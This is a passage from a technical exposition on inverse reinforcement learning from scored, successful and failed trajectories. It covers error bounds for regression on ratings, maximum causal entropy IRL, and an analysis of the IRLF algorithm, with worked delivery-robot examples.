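Regression error makes this worse. Predictions from the true weights differ from the rounded scores by up to δ, so a fit that minimizes the largest error has ε ≤ δ, and its loss is guaranteed to be at most 4δ. This bound is 2R/5 for five bins and R for two. A bound of R guarantees nothing, because no two behaviours inside the hull can differ by more than R. Guaranteeing a loss of at most a tenth of the range would require 20 bins. Ordinary least squares, which both papers use in practice, can have an even larger ε.

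The table shows how rounding affects the six trips' scores when the true weights are (10, −3) and scores run from 0 to 10. A score on the boundary between two bins goes into the upper bin.

| Scale | δ | Fitted weights | 2(δ + ε) | Near-collisions worth accepting for a delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 0 | (10, −3) | 0 | 3 |
| Five bins | 1 | (9.24, −2.53) | 4 | 3 |
| Two bins | 2.5 | (7.79, −1.91) | 10 | 4 |

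With two bins the guarantee is vacuous, but the fitted weights are not bad. They would lead the robot to make one mistake, accepting a fourth near-collision when it should stay at the depot.

### More scores and better coverage

The bound above treats every error as the worst possible one, so more data doesn't improve it. El Asri and colleagues assume instead that the errors in the scores are random and average zero, and they ask how fast these errors cancel out. With n scored trajectories and noise of variance at most s², the mean squared error of the learned reward is, with probability at least 1 − p, at most

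(λ_max/λ_min) · s²(K + 2√(K ln(9/p)) + 2 ln(9/p))/n,

plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n. The squared error is thus of order K/n, and halving the typical error in the reward takes four times as many trajectories.

The ratio in front measures data coverage. λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of Φ(τ)Φ(τ)ᵀ, is small when some combination of features rarely appears in the recordings. λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix for single states, averaged over the distribution of states on which we measure the error. If almost no recorded trip includes a near-collision, λ_min is close to zero and the bound is very large even with many trips.

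A second kind of coverage matters when going from the reward to the value of the resulting policy. The squared loss in value includes a factor of 2(C* + Ĉ)/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, this is 200(C* + Ĉ). C* is large if the best policy spends its time in states that are rare under the distribution used to measure the reward error, and Ĉ is large if the learned policy does. El Asri and colleagues acknowledge that these coefficients can hardly be estimated.

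The theorem also requires n to be at least 6ρ²K ln(9K/p), where ρ is a constant no smaller than 1. For 100 features and p = 0.05, that means about 5,900 trajectories in the most favourable case, ρ = 1. The theorem is better read as a statement about rates than as a guide to how many scores to collect.

A learner that chooses its own trajectories can fix poor coverage. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) uses the same least-squares estimator with a squared penalty and one feature per state-action pair. Its error bound is tight in the directions that past trajectories cover and loose in the others. One of its algorithms adds a bonus for policies whose trajectories explore the poorly covered directions, and the algorithm's total shortfall against the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

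The learner probably has no efficient general method for constructing the trip that would be most useful to have scored if its feature counts are unlike any seen before. Burchfiel and colleagues prove that finding a policy with a given feature expectation is strongly NP-hard. They translate 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part logical clauses, into a decision process with one feature per variable. A clause comes up at random, and the policy picks a variable from it and collects +1 or −1 in that feature. Then, in a state that all clauses share, the policy chooses +1 or −1 for the same variable. All features average zero only if a single choice for each variable cancels everything collected for it, and those choices give a satisfying assignment.

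This argument applies only to policies that always act the same way in the same state. A policy that chooses at random in the shared state can make contradictory choices cancel on average, and linear programming can efficiently find a randomized policy with a given feature expectation. But a judge scores a single trip, not an average over many, and constructing a single trip with given features is also hard. On a map with one feature per location, finding a trip that visits every location exactly once is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-hard.

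### Experiments with simulated judges

Burchfiel and colleagues tested the method on navigation over a satellite image divided into a 45 by 30 grid. They gave each square a true reward by hand, from 10 for road to −10 for trees, and used these rewards to simulate a judge. The learner's five features for each square were the estimated shares of grass, trees, road, dirt and shrubs. They scored the learner by the true value of its final policy, as a fraction of the best achievable value.

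With 30 trajectories from a robot moving at random and scores rounded to five bins, the average result was over 0.8. In a separate test with random errors of up to 100% in each score, nine trajectories were enough to reach almost 0.8. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the experimenters subtracted the lowest reward from all the others to keep values from going negative. As a result, if the best policy stays on roads, a robot that sits on dirt forever already gets about 0.5.

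They then replaced the five features with about 63,000 generic image measurements, such as colour histograms and texture filters. The LASSO version reached more than 0.88 from 30 random trajectories with exact scores. In the last experiment, three demonstrators with different handicaps supplied trajectories on one half of the image. One of them got permanently stuck whenever it entered trees. The learned reward also worked well for a different robot on the other half.

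El Asri and colleagues used 50 randomly generated decision processes, each with 100 states and one feature per state. Total rewards were between 0 and 10, and the simulated judge added noise with a standard deviation of 1 and rounded the result to a whole number. As the number of random trajectories rose from 100 to 1,000, the loss in value fell towards zero.

They also compared the method with two IRL algorithms that ignore scores and assume a good demonstrator: Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm and SCIRL, which is based on classification. The demonstrator acted optimally in some states and randomly in the rest. To match score-based IRL with 300 trajectories, the projection algorithm needed a demonstrator who was optimal in about 60% of the states, and SCIRL needed 40%. With 500 trajectories, the figures rose to 80% and 55%.

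Their last experiment concerned a spoken dialogue system that schedules appointments. Users had rated 1,734 real dialogues from 1 to 10, and the researchers fitted a model to predict the rating from features such as the number of turns and speech-recognition failures. They then used this model to score simulated dialogues conducted at random.

| Policy | Predicted rating | Turns | Task completion |
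|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.88 |
| Learned from 500 dialogues | 8.37 | 5.6 | 0.80 |
| Learned from 1,500 dialogues | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.79 |

The learned policies are quicker but result in worse appointments. They raise predicted satisfaction by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and no user rated them.

Neither paper reports a result for a two-point scale. The coarsest scale with a stated result is the five-bin one.

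### Success and failure as numbers

Regression requires coding the labels as numbers, and the choice of numbers can change which behavior the fitted reward favors. Neither paper includes a threshold b, because a score is meant to be a total reward with a meaningful zero. With success coded as 1 and failure as 0, the six trips give w = (1.06, −0.38), and a delivery with two near-collisions earns 0.29, which beats staying at the depot. With failure coded as −1 instead, the weights are (1.12, −0.76) and the same delivery earns −0.41, so the robot should stay. Fitting b along with w removes the problem, because both codings then give weights in the direction of (1.06, −0.38).

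The figure of R/2 for two bins doesn't carry over directly to success and failure labels, because it assumes that the judge divides successes from failures in the middle of the range. If only the best tenth of the range counts as success, the failures spread over 0.9R, and 2δ rises to 0.9R even with ideal bin centres. R/2 is also only an upper bound on the loss, and the actual loss depends on how the labels relate to the rewards.

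If the success probability is linear, as in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, binary labels are noisy scores. The analysis of El Asri and colleagues then applies once we add b as a constant feature, and the squared error shrinks like K/n.

When labels come from a sharp threshold, the rounding error depends on the trajectory and doesn't average out. Even so, *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations* (Plan and Vershynin, 2015) proves that least squares recovers the direction of the weights from one-bit labels if the features are normally distributed with mean zero. We can split each feature vector into a part along the true weights, which determines the score, and a remainder. Because the features are normally distributed, the remainder is independent of the score and hence of the label, so regression gives it no weight on average. The error again falls like √(K/n), and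 the method doesn't require knowing the judge's threshold rule.

Feature counts summed over many steps may be roughly normal, but counts of rare events are not. *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements* (2012) shows that for some non-normal distributions, two very different weight vectors produce identical labels even with infinitely many measurements. For instance, if two features only take the values 1 and −1, the weights (1, ½) and (1, −½) always give totals with the same sign, so no method could tell them apart from the labels.

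An obvious failure can also distort the weights that least squares finds. If we add a seventh trip to the delivery data, a failure with one arrival and 12 near-collisions, the maximum-margin boundary stays where it was, as it should. But least squares tries to score every failure at 0, as if 12 near-collisions were exactly as bad as two. The weights change from (1.06, −0.38) to (0.73, −0.08), and the robot would now accept nine near-collisions rather than two to make a delivery.

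The same problem appears with finer rating scales. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural-network reward on ratings such as "bad" and "good", with a loss that pulls each trajectory's total reward towards the middle of its class. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, prove that this loss can exclude the true reward, because trajectories in the same class can have different total rewards. Their alternative uses only the order of the classes. With two classes, this requires every success to score higher than every failure.

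White and colleagues tested two classes, with mixed results. When one of the researchers rated a simulated running robot, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. With simulated ratings of a four-legged robot, two or three classes worked better than larger numbers, possibly because of where the experimenters set the class boundaries. In a study with 20 volunteers, all ratings used two classes. On the two tasks with a measurable reward, the robots learned from these ratings about as well as they did from pairwise comparisons, or better. So two classes can be enough to train a robot, at least with a network that also learns its own features.

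People seem to prefer finer scales when they have the choice. Kharyal and colleagues let eight participants choose how many classes to use, with a minimum of two, and they chose between 4 and 12. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) argues that classification wastes information when ratings have a numerical meaning, and adds regression to it. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), Liu, Wu and colleagues collect scores from 0 to 10 but use them only to decide how confidently to prefer one trajectory to another, so the learner doesn't depend on the numbers themselves being accurate. Real users used about 300 scores to teach a simulated arm to press a button.

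### When the label is not a sum

Fitting the weights to scores assumes that a score is a sum of rewards over steps. Burchfiel and colleagues state this assumption and compare it to the usual one in IRL, that an expert maximizes a sum of rewards. But a judge who marks out of ten is probably not adding up rewards, since two perfect deliveries in one trip can't score 20. If the judge marks average quality, the learner should divide the feature counts by the length of the trip before fitting.

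A label based only on the final outcome can still fit the assumption. If success means only arriving, an arrival feature that equals 1 at the last step captures it. An additive score can fail to match the labels when success requires several things at once. Suppose a trip succeeds if the robot arrives with at most one near-collision, and consider four trips with arrival and near-collision counts of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2). Under any additive score, the second and third trips must together earn as much as the first and fourth, because their counts add up to the same totals. But the labels of the second and third sum to 1, while those of the first and fourth sum to 0. Least squares misses each label by a quarter, and adding more copies of the same trips doesn't remove the error. A classifier can still separate the trips, because it only needs to score the second above the threshold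 and the others below.

Fitting weights to outcome labels can also reward the wrong steps. If failed trips end early, for example because a supervisor stops the robot, successful trips last longer and so include more minutes of driving. If no feature records the arrival itself, regression will give driving time a positive weight, and a planner using the fitted reward would take detours.

The order of events can also matter. A near-collision just before the handover may spoil a judge's impression more than one at the start, but both add 1 to the count. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that people judge each step independently. Its models infer a reward for each step from a label on the whole trajectory, and let that reward depend on what came before the step. Regression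 was simple because Φ(τ) alone determined the score, which is no longer true in these models.

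## Imitating successes while moving away from failures

Classification and regression compare the recorded trips with each other. Maximum-entropy imitation compares them with what the robot would do under the current weights, so the fitting loop must include a model of the world and a planner, but it can learn informative weights from successes alone. Shiarlis and colleagues extended this approach to failures, first at a 2015 workshop and then in a 2016 paper. Their method, IRLF, adds one term to maximum causal entropy IRL, so we start with the version that uses only successes.

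### Matching the successes as randomly as possible

Let μ̃^D be the average feature count of the set D of successful trajectories. For the delivery robot, μ̃^D is (1, 1/3). The learner looks for a policy π whose feature expectation μ^π equals μ̃^D. Such a policy has the same average reward as the successful trajectories, whatever the true weights are.

Usually, many policies pass this test. Ignoring arrivals, suppose the robot meets three people on every trip, one after another, and can either wait for each person or squeeze past, which counts as a near-collision. It could squeeze past the first person on a third of its trips and always wait for the other two, or it could squeeze past each person with probability 1/9. Both policies average 1/3 near-collisions per trip.

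Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, choose the matching policy with the highest causal entropy,

H(π) = E[−Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ)],

which measures how unpredictable the actions are. The first policy has an entropy of 0.64 and the second 1.05, the highest of any policy that matches. This makes sense because the averages contain no evidence that the first person deserves different treatment. Ziebart and colleagues also prove a guarantee about prediction. If an adversary may pick the true behaviour from everything consistent with the averages, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss.

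"Causal" means that each action depends only on what has happened so far (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, 2026). The earlier maximum entropy IRL method used the entropy of the whole trajectory, which includes the environment's randomness. Gleave and Toyer warn that this favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes (*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

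The earlier choice between a corridor and a lobby, where only the lobby has an uncertain outcome, illustrates the problem. If all weights are zero, neither route is better, and maximizing causal entropy gives each a probability of 1/2. Maximizing the entropy of the whole trajectory gives the lobby a probability of 2/3, because its uncertain outcome adds to that entropy. The two methods agree in a deterministic world.

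### How the constraint turns into a reward

The standard way to maximize something under an equality constraint is to move the constraint into the objective, with a multiplier for each part. Here this gives the Lagrangian

L(π, w) = H(π) + w·(μ^π − μ̃^D),

with one multiplier wₖ per feature. The learner maximizes L over policies and minimizes the result over w. If the policy misses the target on some feature, changing that feature's multiplier lowers L, so the minimization settles only when the features match.

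For fixed w, the term w·μ̃^D is constant, so the policy has to maximize H(π) + w·μ^π. The second term is the expected total reward when the reward is w·φ(s,a), so the multipliers w are the reward weights. The first term, H(π), adds a bonus for randomness.

A planner finds this policy by working backwards from the end of the task:

Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

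π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and V is zero after the last step. This is the soft Bellman backup. The ordinary backup sets V(s) to the largest Q(s,a). The logarithm of the summed exponentials is close to that maximum when one action's value is much higher than the others (for values of 5 and 0 it gives 5.007), but every action still contributes to it. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and every action keeps some probability. Gleave and Toyer explain that this lets the model treat a demonstrator's poor choices as random mistakes.

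Once the planner has a policy, the learner runs it forward from the start states to compute μ^π. The derivative of L with respect to w is μ^π − μ̃^D, so gradient descent gives the update

w ← w − α(μ^π − μ̃^D),

where α is the step size. If the policy has more near-collisions than the successful trips did, their weight goes down. Then the planner runs again.

In the three-person example, what happens after a meeting doesn't depend on the choice made there, so the backup gives the same probability, σ(w₂), of squeezing past at each meeting. The expected number of near-collisions is 3σ(w₂). With α = 1, the updates are as follows.

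| Updates so far | w₂ | Expected near-collisions | Next change in w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 | −1.17 |
| 1 | −1.17 | 0.71 | −0.38 |
| 2 | −1.55 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| limit | −2.08 | 0.33 | 0 |

At the limit, σ(w₂) = 1/9, which is the evenly spread policy from before.

The search for w can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, because L is linear in w for any one policy and the maximum of many linear functions is convex. Gleave and Toyer also show that the update follows the gradient of the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, provided that the recorded transitions follow the model, which is only approximately true of a small dataset. The learned reward is thus the one that makes the successful trips most probable. But Kim and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators did often, even when it wasn't the best choice.

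### What successes alone can establish

The weight of −2.08 came from successes only. Earlier, the same three successes either forced w₂ to zero or left its size open, depending on how the learner interpreted "success". The additional information here comes from the model of the world, in which a robot acting at random would have 1.5 near-collisions per trip. The successful trips had far fewer, so the demonstrator was probably avoiding near-collisions.

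The weight depends on that model as much as on the data. If the robot met only one person per trip, matching the same average would require σ(w₂) = 1/3, so w₂ would be −0.69. This weight would suggest that the demonstrator cares less about near-collisions, even though the recordings have the same feature counts.

Planning for the highest reward, without the entropy bonus, can improve on the demonstrations. Under w₂ = −2.08, the imitating robot still squeezes past one person in nine, but a robot that maximizes reward always waits. Ziebart and colleagues tried this with a simulated helicopter, using five flawed 100-step attempts at hovering that they generated by adding noise to a good controller. The optimal controller for the learned cost did better than these attempts when measured by the original cost. A rival method, maximum margin planning, did badly because it searched for a cost under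 which the flawed flights were optimal, and no such cost existed.

The weight on arrivals, w₁, can grow without limit, as weights do in logistic regression on separable data. All three successful trips included an arrival, so the policy would have to arrive with probability 1 to match them. If the robot can stay at the depot, the soft policy gives that option some probability under any finite weights, so the expected number of arrivals stays below 1 and w₁ keeps growing. The theorem of Ziebart and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that every action has positive probability. They suggest matching the averages only within a small tolerance, which keeps the weights finite.

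### Two ways of adding failures that did not work

Let F be the set of failed trajectories and μ̃^F its average feature count, which is (2/3, 5/3) for the delivery robot. Shiarlis and colleagues want the policy's feature expectations to match μ̃^D and be unlike μ̃^F. The first requirement is a linear equation in the feature expectations, but the second is harder to express mathematically.

The obvious attempt is to demand a minimum distance on every feature,

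|μ̃^F_k − μ^π_k| > αₖ,

and to make the distances αₖ as large as possible. Shiarlis and colleagues rejected this because the constraint is nonlinear, and attempts to linearize it quickly became complicated and hard to interpret. The absolute value is the source of the difficulty. A policy can be far from the failures by having many more near-collisions or many fewer, and the values in between are forbidden. With K features there are 2^K combinations of sides, each a separate region to search.

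They also considered dropping the constraint and adding θ·(μ^π − μ̃^F) to the objective, where θ is a new vector that the learner chooses together with the policy. The learner then has to find a point that is stationary in both π and θ, which is hard to analyse and takes a lot of computation, because μ^π has to be recalculated every time the backup changes the policy. A simpler objection is that the new term is linear in θ, so unless the policy's averages exactly match those of the failures, making θ longer in the right direction increases the objective without limit.

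### Slack variables and a penalty

The version that works gives the difference a name, z, and puts a price on long vectors θ. The learner maximizes

H(π) + θ·z − (λ/2)‖θ‖²

over π, θ and z, subject to

μ^π|D = μ̃^D  and  μ^π|F − μ̃^F = z.

Here μ^π|D is the policy's feature expectation when it starts where the successful trajectories started, and μ^π|F is its feature expectation when it starts where the failed ones started. The second constraint only measures how far the policy is from the failures on each feature. It doesn't restrict the policy, because the slack variables z can take any value.

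For a given policy, z is fixed, and we can find the best θ by hand. The expression θ·z − (λ/2)‖θ‖² is largest at θ = z/λ, where it equals ‖z‖²/(2λ). IRLF is therefore looking for a policy that matches the successes and maximizes

H(π) + ‖μ^π|F − μ̃^F‖²/(2λ).

λ therefore sets the trade-off between randomness and squared distance from the failures, and a smaller λ gives the failures more influence.

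To get the weights, we form the Lagrangian again, with multipliers w^D for the successes and w^F for the failures:

L = H(π) + θ·z − (λ/2)‖θ‖² + w^D·(μ^π|D − μ̃^D) + w^F·(μ^π|F − μ̃^F − z).

The derivative with respect to θ is z − λθ, and the derivative with respect to z is θ − w^F. Setting both to zero gives θ = w^F and z = λw^F. Substituting these back leaves

H(π) − (λ/2)‖w^F‖² + w^D·(μ^π|D − μ̃^D) + w^F·(μ^π|F − μ̃^F).

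The policy appears here in the entropy and in two reward terms, one with weights w^D and one with weights w^F. Shiarlis and colleagues combine them, so that the planner can use the same soft Bellman backup as before with the reward

R(s,a) = (w^D + w^F)·φ(s,a).

Combining the terms is exact only if both datasets have the same distribution of start states. Suppose all successes started in one building and all failures in another, with no path between them. The Lagrangian would apply w^D only in the first building and w^F only in the second. IRLF uses their sum everywhere. This is sensible if the same reward should hold in both buildings, but it doesn't follow from the optimization problem.

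The derivative with respect to w^D is μ^π|D − μ̃^D, as before, so w^D keeps its gradient update. The derivative with respect to w^F is μ^π|F − μ̃^F − λw^F. It is zero when

w^F = (μ^π|F − μ̃^F)/λ,

and the algorithm sets w^F directly to this value. Shiarlis and colleagues describe it as the minimizing solution. That isn't true in general, because the term −(λ/2)‖w^F‖² curves downward, and for large λ the formula gives a maximum over w^F. The convexity that protected the search for w in the original method is gone. The formula is also circular, since the policy on the right-hand side depends on w^F.

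### The two weight vectors for the delivery robot

Suppose that the delivery robot's policy already matches the successes, and that all six trips began in the same place. Then

w^F = [(1, 1/3) − (2/3, 5/3)]/λ = (1/3, −4/3)/λ.

The weight on arrivals is positive because the policy always arrives, while only two of the three failed trips did. The weight on near-collisions is negative and four times as large in magnitude, because the failed trips had many more of them than the policy does. The failure term lowers the reward by 1.33 for each near-collision when λ = 1, and by 13.3 when λ = 0.1.

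This is again the difference of means, the direction that ranked the successful S2 below the failed F2. Alone, w^F would give the same wrong ranking here. But the reward uses the sum of w^F and w^D, and w^D keeps changing until the policy under that sum matches the successes.

The size of w^F also depends on the units of the features. If an engineer records distance in centimetres instead of metres, the difference in averages, and therefore the weight, becomes 100 times as large. The feature it multiplies is also 100 times as large, so the failure term's contribution to the reward grows by a factor of 10,000. Putting the features on similar scales first makes sense because the same λ applies to all of them.

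### The algorithm

IRLF takes as input the states, the actions, the transition model T, the features and the two datasets. The user also chooses a step size α, a starting value for λ, a factor α_λ below 1 and a floor λ_min. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Compute the average feature counts μ̃^D and μ̃^F.
2. Count how often each state came first in D, and do the same for F.
3. Set w^F to zero and w^D to random values.
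4. Compute the reward (w^D + w^F)·φ(s,a) for every state and action.
5. Run the soft Bellman backup to get a policy π.
6. Run π forward from the start states of the successes to get μ^π|D, and from those of the failures to get μ^π|F.
7. Update w^D ← w^D − α(μ^π|D − μ̃^D).
8. Replace w^F with (μ^π|F − μ̃^F)/λ.
9. If λ is above λ_min, multiply it by α_λ.
10. Go back to step 4 until the weights stop changing, then return the reward and the policy.

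Steps 2 and 6 use separate start states to keep the comparisons fair. If the failed trips all began in a crowded hall and the successful ones in an empty corridor, they would differ in near-collisions even if the same driver had driven both. Starting the policy in the hall when comparing it with the failures, and in the corridor when comparing it with the successes, keeps the starting place from biasing either comparison.

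In steps 7 and 8, the success weights accumulate many small corrections, while the failure weights depend only on the latest policy. Shiarlis and colleagues warn that performance may therefore oscillate, because a small change in w^D can come with a large change in w^F.

### Why λ starts high and comes down

To damp these oscillations, Shiarlis and colleagues start with a λ so large that w^F is almost zero, and lower it at every iteration. If λ starts at 10 and is multiplied by 0.9 each time, it falls below 1 after 22 iterations. Osa and colleagues describe this as finding good weights for the successes before turning to the failures.

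In the three-person example, the updates become unstable when λ is too small. We keep the failures' average of 5/3 near-collisions, start from zero weights and set α = 1. With λ fixed at 1, the updates settle at w^D₂ = −0.75 and w^F₂ = −1.33, which add up to −2.08, the weight learned from the successes alone. With λ fixed at 0.2, they never settle. The expected number of near-collisions stays close to zero for about twenty iterations, climbs to almost three within a few more, and then drops back.

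Near the matching policy, a small increase δ in the total weight raises the expected number of near-collisions by 0.30δ, where 0.30 is the variance of that number. Step 8 then raises w^F₂ by 0.30δ/λ. If λ is below 0.30, this increase is larger than δ, and the error grows until w^D has moved far enough to reverse it. Lowering λ gradually would delay the swings in this example, but they would still return if the floor λ_min were below 0.30.

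A high starting value of λ also protects against an early push in the wrong direction. The formula for w^F moves the policy further from the failures in whichever direction it already differs from them. If the robot met four people per trip instead of three, a random policy would average two near-collisions per trip, slightly more than in the failed trips. The first w^F₂ would then be +0.33/λ, which rewards near-collisions. With a large λ this reward is negligible, and w^D can move the policy to the successes' side of the failures before the failure term becomes strong.

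### Failures that were partly right

Shiarlis and colleagues argue that the updates pulling the policy towards the successes and pushing it away from the failures don't cancel on a feature where the two agree. As the gradient updates bring the policy close to the successes on that feature, they also bring it close to the failures, so the difference μ^π|F − μ̃^F shrinks and the failure weight shrinks with it. On a feature where successes and failures disagree, moving the policy towards the successes increases the difference, so the failure weight grows.

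Suppose the delivery robot's only failures are F1 and F3, whose average is (1, 5/2). Once the policy matches the successes, w^F = (0, −2.17)/λ, so the failures affect only the weight on near-collisions. When every trip includes an arrival, IRLF can give arrivals a positive weight, unlike classification, because a robot that could have stayed at the depot would arrive less often than the demonstrator did.

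This argument holds better at the end of the process than at the beginning. Early on, a policy that arrives only half the time averages 0.5 arrivals, below the failures' average of one, so w^F₁ is −0.5/λ and the failure term discourages arriving. A large initial λ limits the damage here too.

The two datasets can have different features. Shiarlis and colleagues point out that a designer could describe failures with features that are more informative about what went wrong, such as how long the robot blocked a doorway. The reward is then w^D·φ^D(s,a) + w^F·φ^F(s,a), with one feature list for each dataset. Shiarlis and colleagues left this for future work.

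Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) built something close to it in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network computes the success part of the reward from raw images. The failure part is a linear function of the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, with weights from the IRLF formula. The failures are the learner's own attempts. A person divides the task into stages, and when the learner can't finish a stage within a set number of steps, that attempt is added to F and the person demonstrates the stage.

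### A model of the world and repeated planning

IRLF plans in every iteration, which requires T for every state and action. Most of its computation comes from the method it extends. The failure term adds only one more forward run of the policy, from the failures' start states.

For the telepresence robot, Shiarlis and colleagues divided positions and orientations into 837,808 states, with nine actions in each. The backup must therefore compute about 7.5 million values for every time step it looks ahead, and repeat this after each update. Most of the states came from combining the robot's position with the person's, so adding a second person would multiply their number many times over. Pan and colleagues kept the same loop of planning and updating, and their largest problem had about 5,000 states.

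Shiarlis and colleagues had no transition model for the real robot, so they estimated one from the successful trajectories. Those recordings show how people move around a robot that behaves well, but they probably contain much less information about how people react to one that drives at them. The planner has to predict those reactions whenever it considers the behaviour in F. An error in T affects both the weights and the final plan, as the three-person example showed when the number of people changed.

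Osa and colleagues note that in many robotic applications the transition probabilities are unknown, so the learner must estimate a model or work from samples. Much of the later work on maximum-entropy IRL does one or the other. According to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), researchers extended the method to large observation spaces by assuming a deterministic world, which simplifies the mathematics. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches feature expectations estimated from samples and alternates between updating the reward and the policy.

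These methods learn from positive examples only. Xie, Li and Zhang, in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use failures without a transition model, but to do so they replace the IRLF term. They derive half-spaces (linear inequalities) from the conditions for a policy to be optimal, and use them to include the failed attempts in Bayesian IRL, which estimates a probability distribution over rewards.

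## What the failure term changes: analysis and experiments

In every experiment that Shiarlis and colleagues report, IRLF beats ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL on the main measure. Their equations have two consequences that they don't state and that affect how to interpret this result. The failure term can give the problem several local optima, and IRLF run to full convergence ends with the policy that ordinary IRL would have found from the successes alone.

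### A problem with more than one peak

As we saw, among the policies that match the successes, IRLF looks for the one that maximizes

H(π) + ‖μ^π|F − μ̃^F‖²/(2λ).

Without the second term, this is a convex problem if we describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state at each step. Feature expectations are linear in those frequencies and entropy is concave, so any local maximum is also global. Gleave and Toyer note that the same problem is generally not convex when we describe the policy by its action probabilities. The squared distance in the second term is convex, however, and maximizing it drives the policy away from the failures in either direction. With this term, any local maximum is guaranteed to be global only if the entropy curves downward at least as strongly as the squared distance curves upward.

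Suppose the failed trips all began in a warehouse that no successful trip could reach. The robot meets three forklifts there, one after another, and can wait for each or squeeze past it. The failed trips averaged 5/3 near-misses. Matching the successes places no restriction on what the robot does in the warehouse, so the objective there depends only on the entropy and the distance from 5/3. If λ is at least 0.75, the objective has one peak. With λ = 0.5 it has two, at 0.13 and 2.59 near-misses per trip. Both are unlike the failures, but at the second peak the robot squeezes past almost every forklift.

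The first peak is higher (2.90 against 2.05), but IRLF may not find it. The algorithm starts w^D at random values, and the successful trips never correct the weight on forklifts. If that weight starts at zero, the updates lead to an average of 0.13 near-misses. If it starts at 0.5, the first policy averages 1.87, which is more than the failures did, and the updates raise the average to 2.83. Starting with a large λ and lowering it doesn't help, because this leaves the initial weight unchanged.

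The search for weights in ordinary IRL is also convex, but only for some losses. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the likelihood of the demonstrations gives a convex loss in a deterministic world, but constructs a stochastic world in which the reward halfway between two others has a higher loss than either. In IRLF, the Lagrangian has no upper bound over θ and z, whatever the weights are. With θ = z/λ, it contains ‖z‖²/(2λ) − w^F·z, which grows without limit as z gets longer. Shiarlis and colleagues substitute θ = w^F and z = λw^F, which is a saddle point.

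### The same policy with or without failures

Suppose IRLF has converged, so the policy and weights no longer change. The algorithm adjusts w^D whenever the policy's average differs from that of the successes, so the two averages must now be equal. Because the policy comes from the soft Bellman backup, the policy also maximizes H(π) + w·μ^π|D, where w = w^D + w^F. Any other policy with the same average has the same w·μ^π|D and therefore can't have higher entropy. IRLF has thus found the highest-entropy policy that matches the successes' average, which is also the goal of ordinary IRL.

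We can see the same thing in the optimization problem when both datasets have the same distribution of start states. In that case, μ^π|F equals μ^π|D, which the matching constraint fixes. For the delivery robot, every policy that matches the successful trips averages (1, 1/3), while the failed trips average (2/3, 5/3). The squared distance is (1/3)² + (4/3)² = 17/9, so each of these policies gets the same bonus of 0.94/λ, and the bonus can't affect which one is chosen.

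The failures affect only how the total weight divides between w^D and w^F. In the earlier example with three people, where we ignored arrivals, λ = 1 gave −0.75 for w^D and −1.33 for w^F, or −2.08 together. With λ = 0.5, the failure weight doubles to −2.67 and the success weight becomes +0.59. A positive weight would reward near-collisions if we used it alone, but here it only cancels the excess. We could even replace the failed trips with trips that had no near-collisions at all. The failure weight would then be +0.33 and the success weight −2.41, which again add up to −2.08. (With arrivals included, no run converges exactly, because the weight on arrivals grows without limit.)

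In the version of the paper's abstract in Oxford University's repository, Shiarlis and colleagues say that the new formulation handles both kinds of demonstration "while remaining convex". The published abstract omits those words. The claim is correct if the start states have the same distribution, because the failure term is then a constant. It can be false if the distributions differ, which is the only case in which failures can change the solution to the optimization problem.

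If the start states differ, the argument about the algorithm still applies to every situation reachable from the start of a successful trip. Once the algorithm converges, the failures can change the reward only where the successes leave it undetermined, as in the warehouse.

Failures that begin in the same start states as the successes don't help a fully converged reward generalize to new places. If a change in the weights leaves the learned policy the same from all those starts, it must change every policy's expected reward by the same amount, including that of the policy that produced the failures. The failures and the learned policy therefore don't differ in the direction of that change, so w^F is zero along it, apart from sampling error.

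### How failures matter before convergence

We can also work out what the failures do along the way. Let wₜ be the total weight vector after t updates and μₜ the feature expectation of the policy it produces. With shared start states and a fixed λ, combining the two update rules gives, from the second update onwards,

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − α(μₜ − μ̃^D) + (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)/λ.

The failures' average μ̃^F has cancelled, so it enters only the first update, when w^F changes from zero to (μ₀ − μ̃^F)/λ. The first two terms on the right are ordinary IRL. The last term pushes the weights further in roughly the direction they have just moved. This is called momentum, and people often add it deliberately to speed up gradient descent. Near the solution of the three-person example, the term adds 0.30/λ times the previous step, which is why the updates became unstable when λ fell below 0.30.

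If λ falls during the run, each reduction brings μ̃^F back into the update by adding the term (1/λₜ − 1/λₜ₋₁)(μₜ₋₁ − μ̃^F), where λₜ is the value used in the update to wₜ₊₁. This term is zero after λ reaches its floor.

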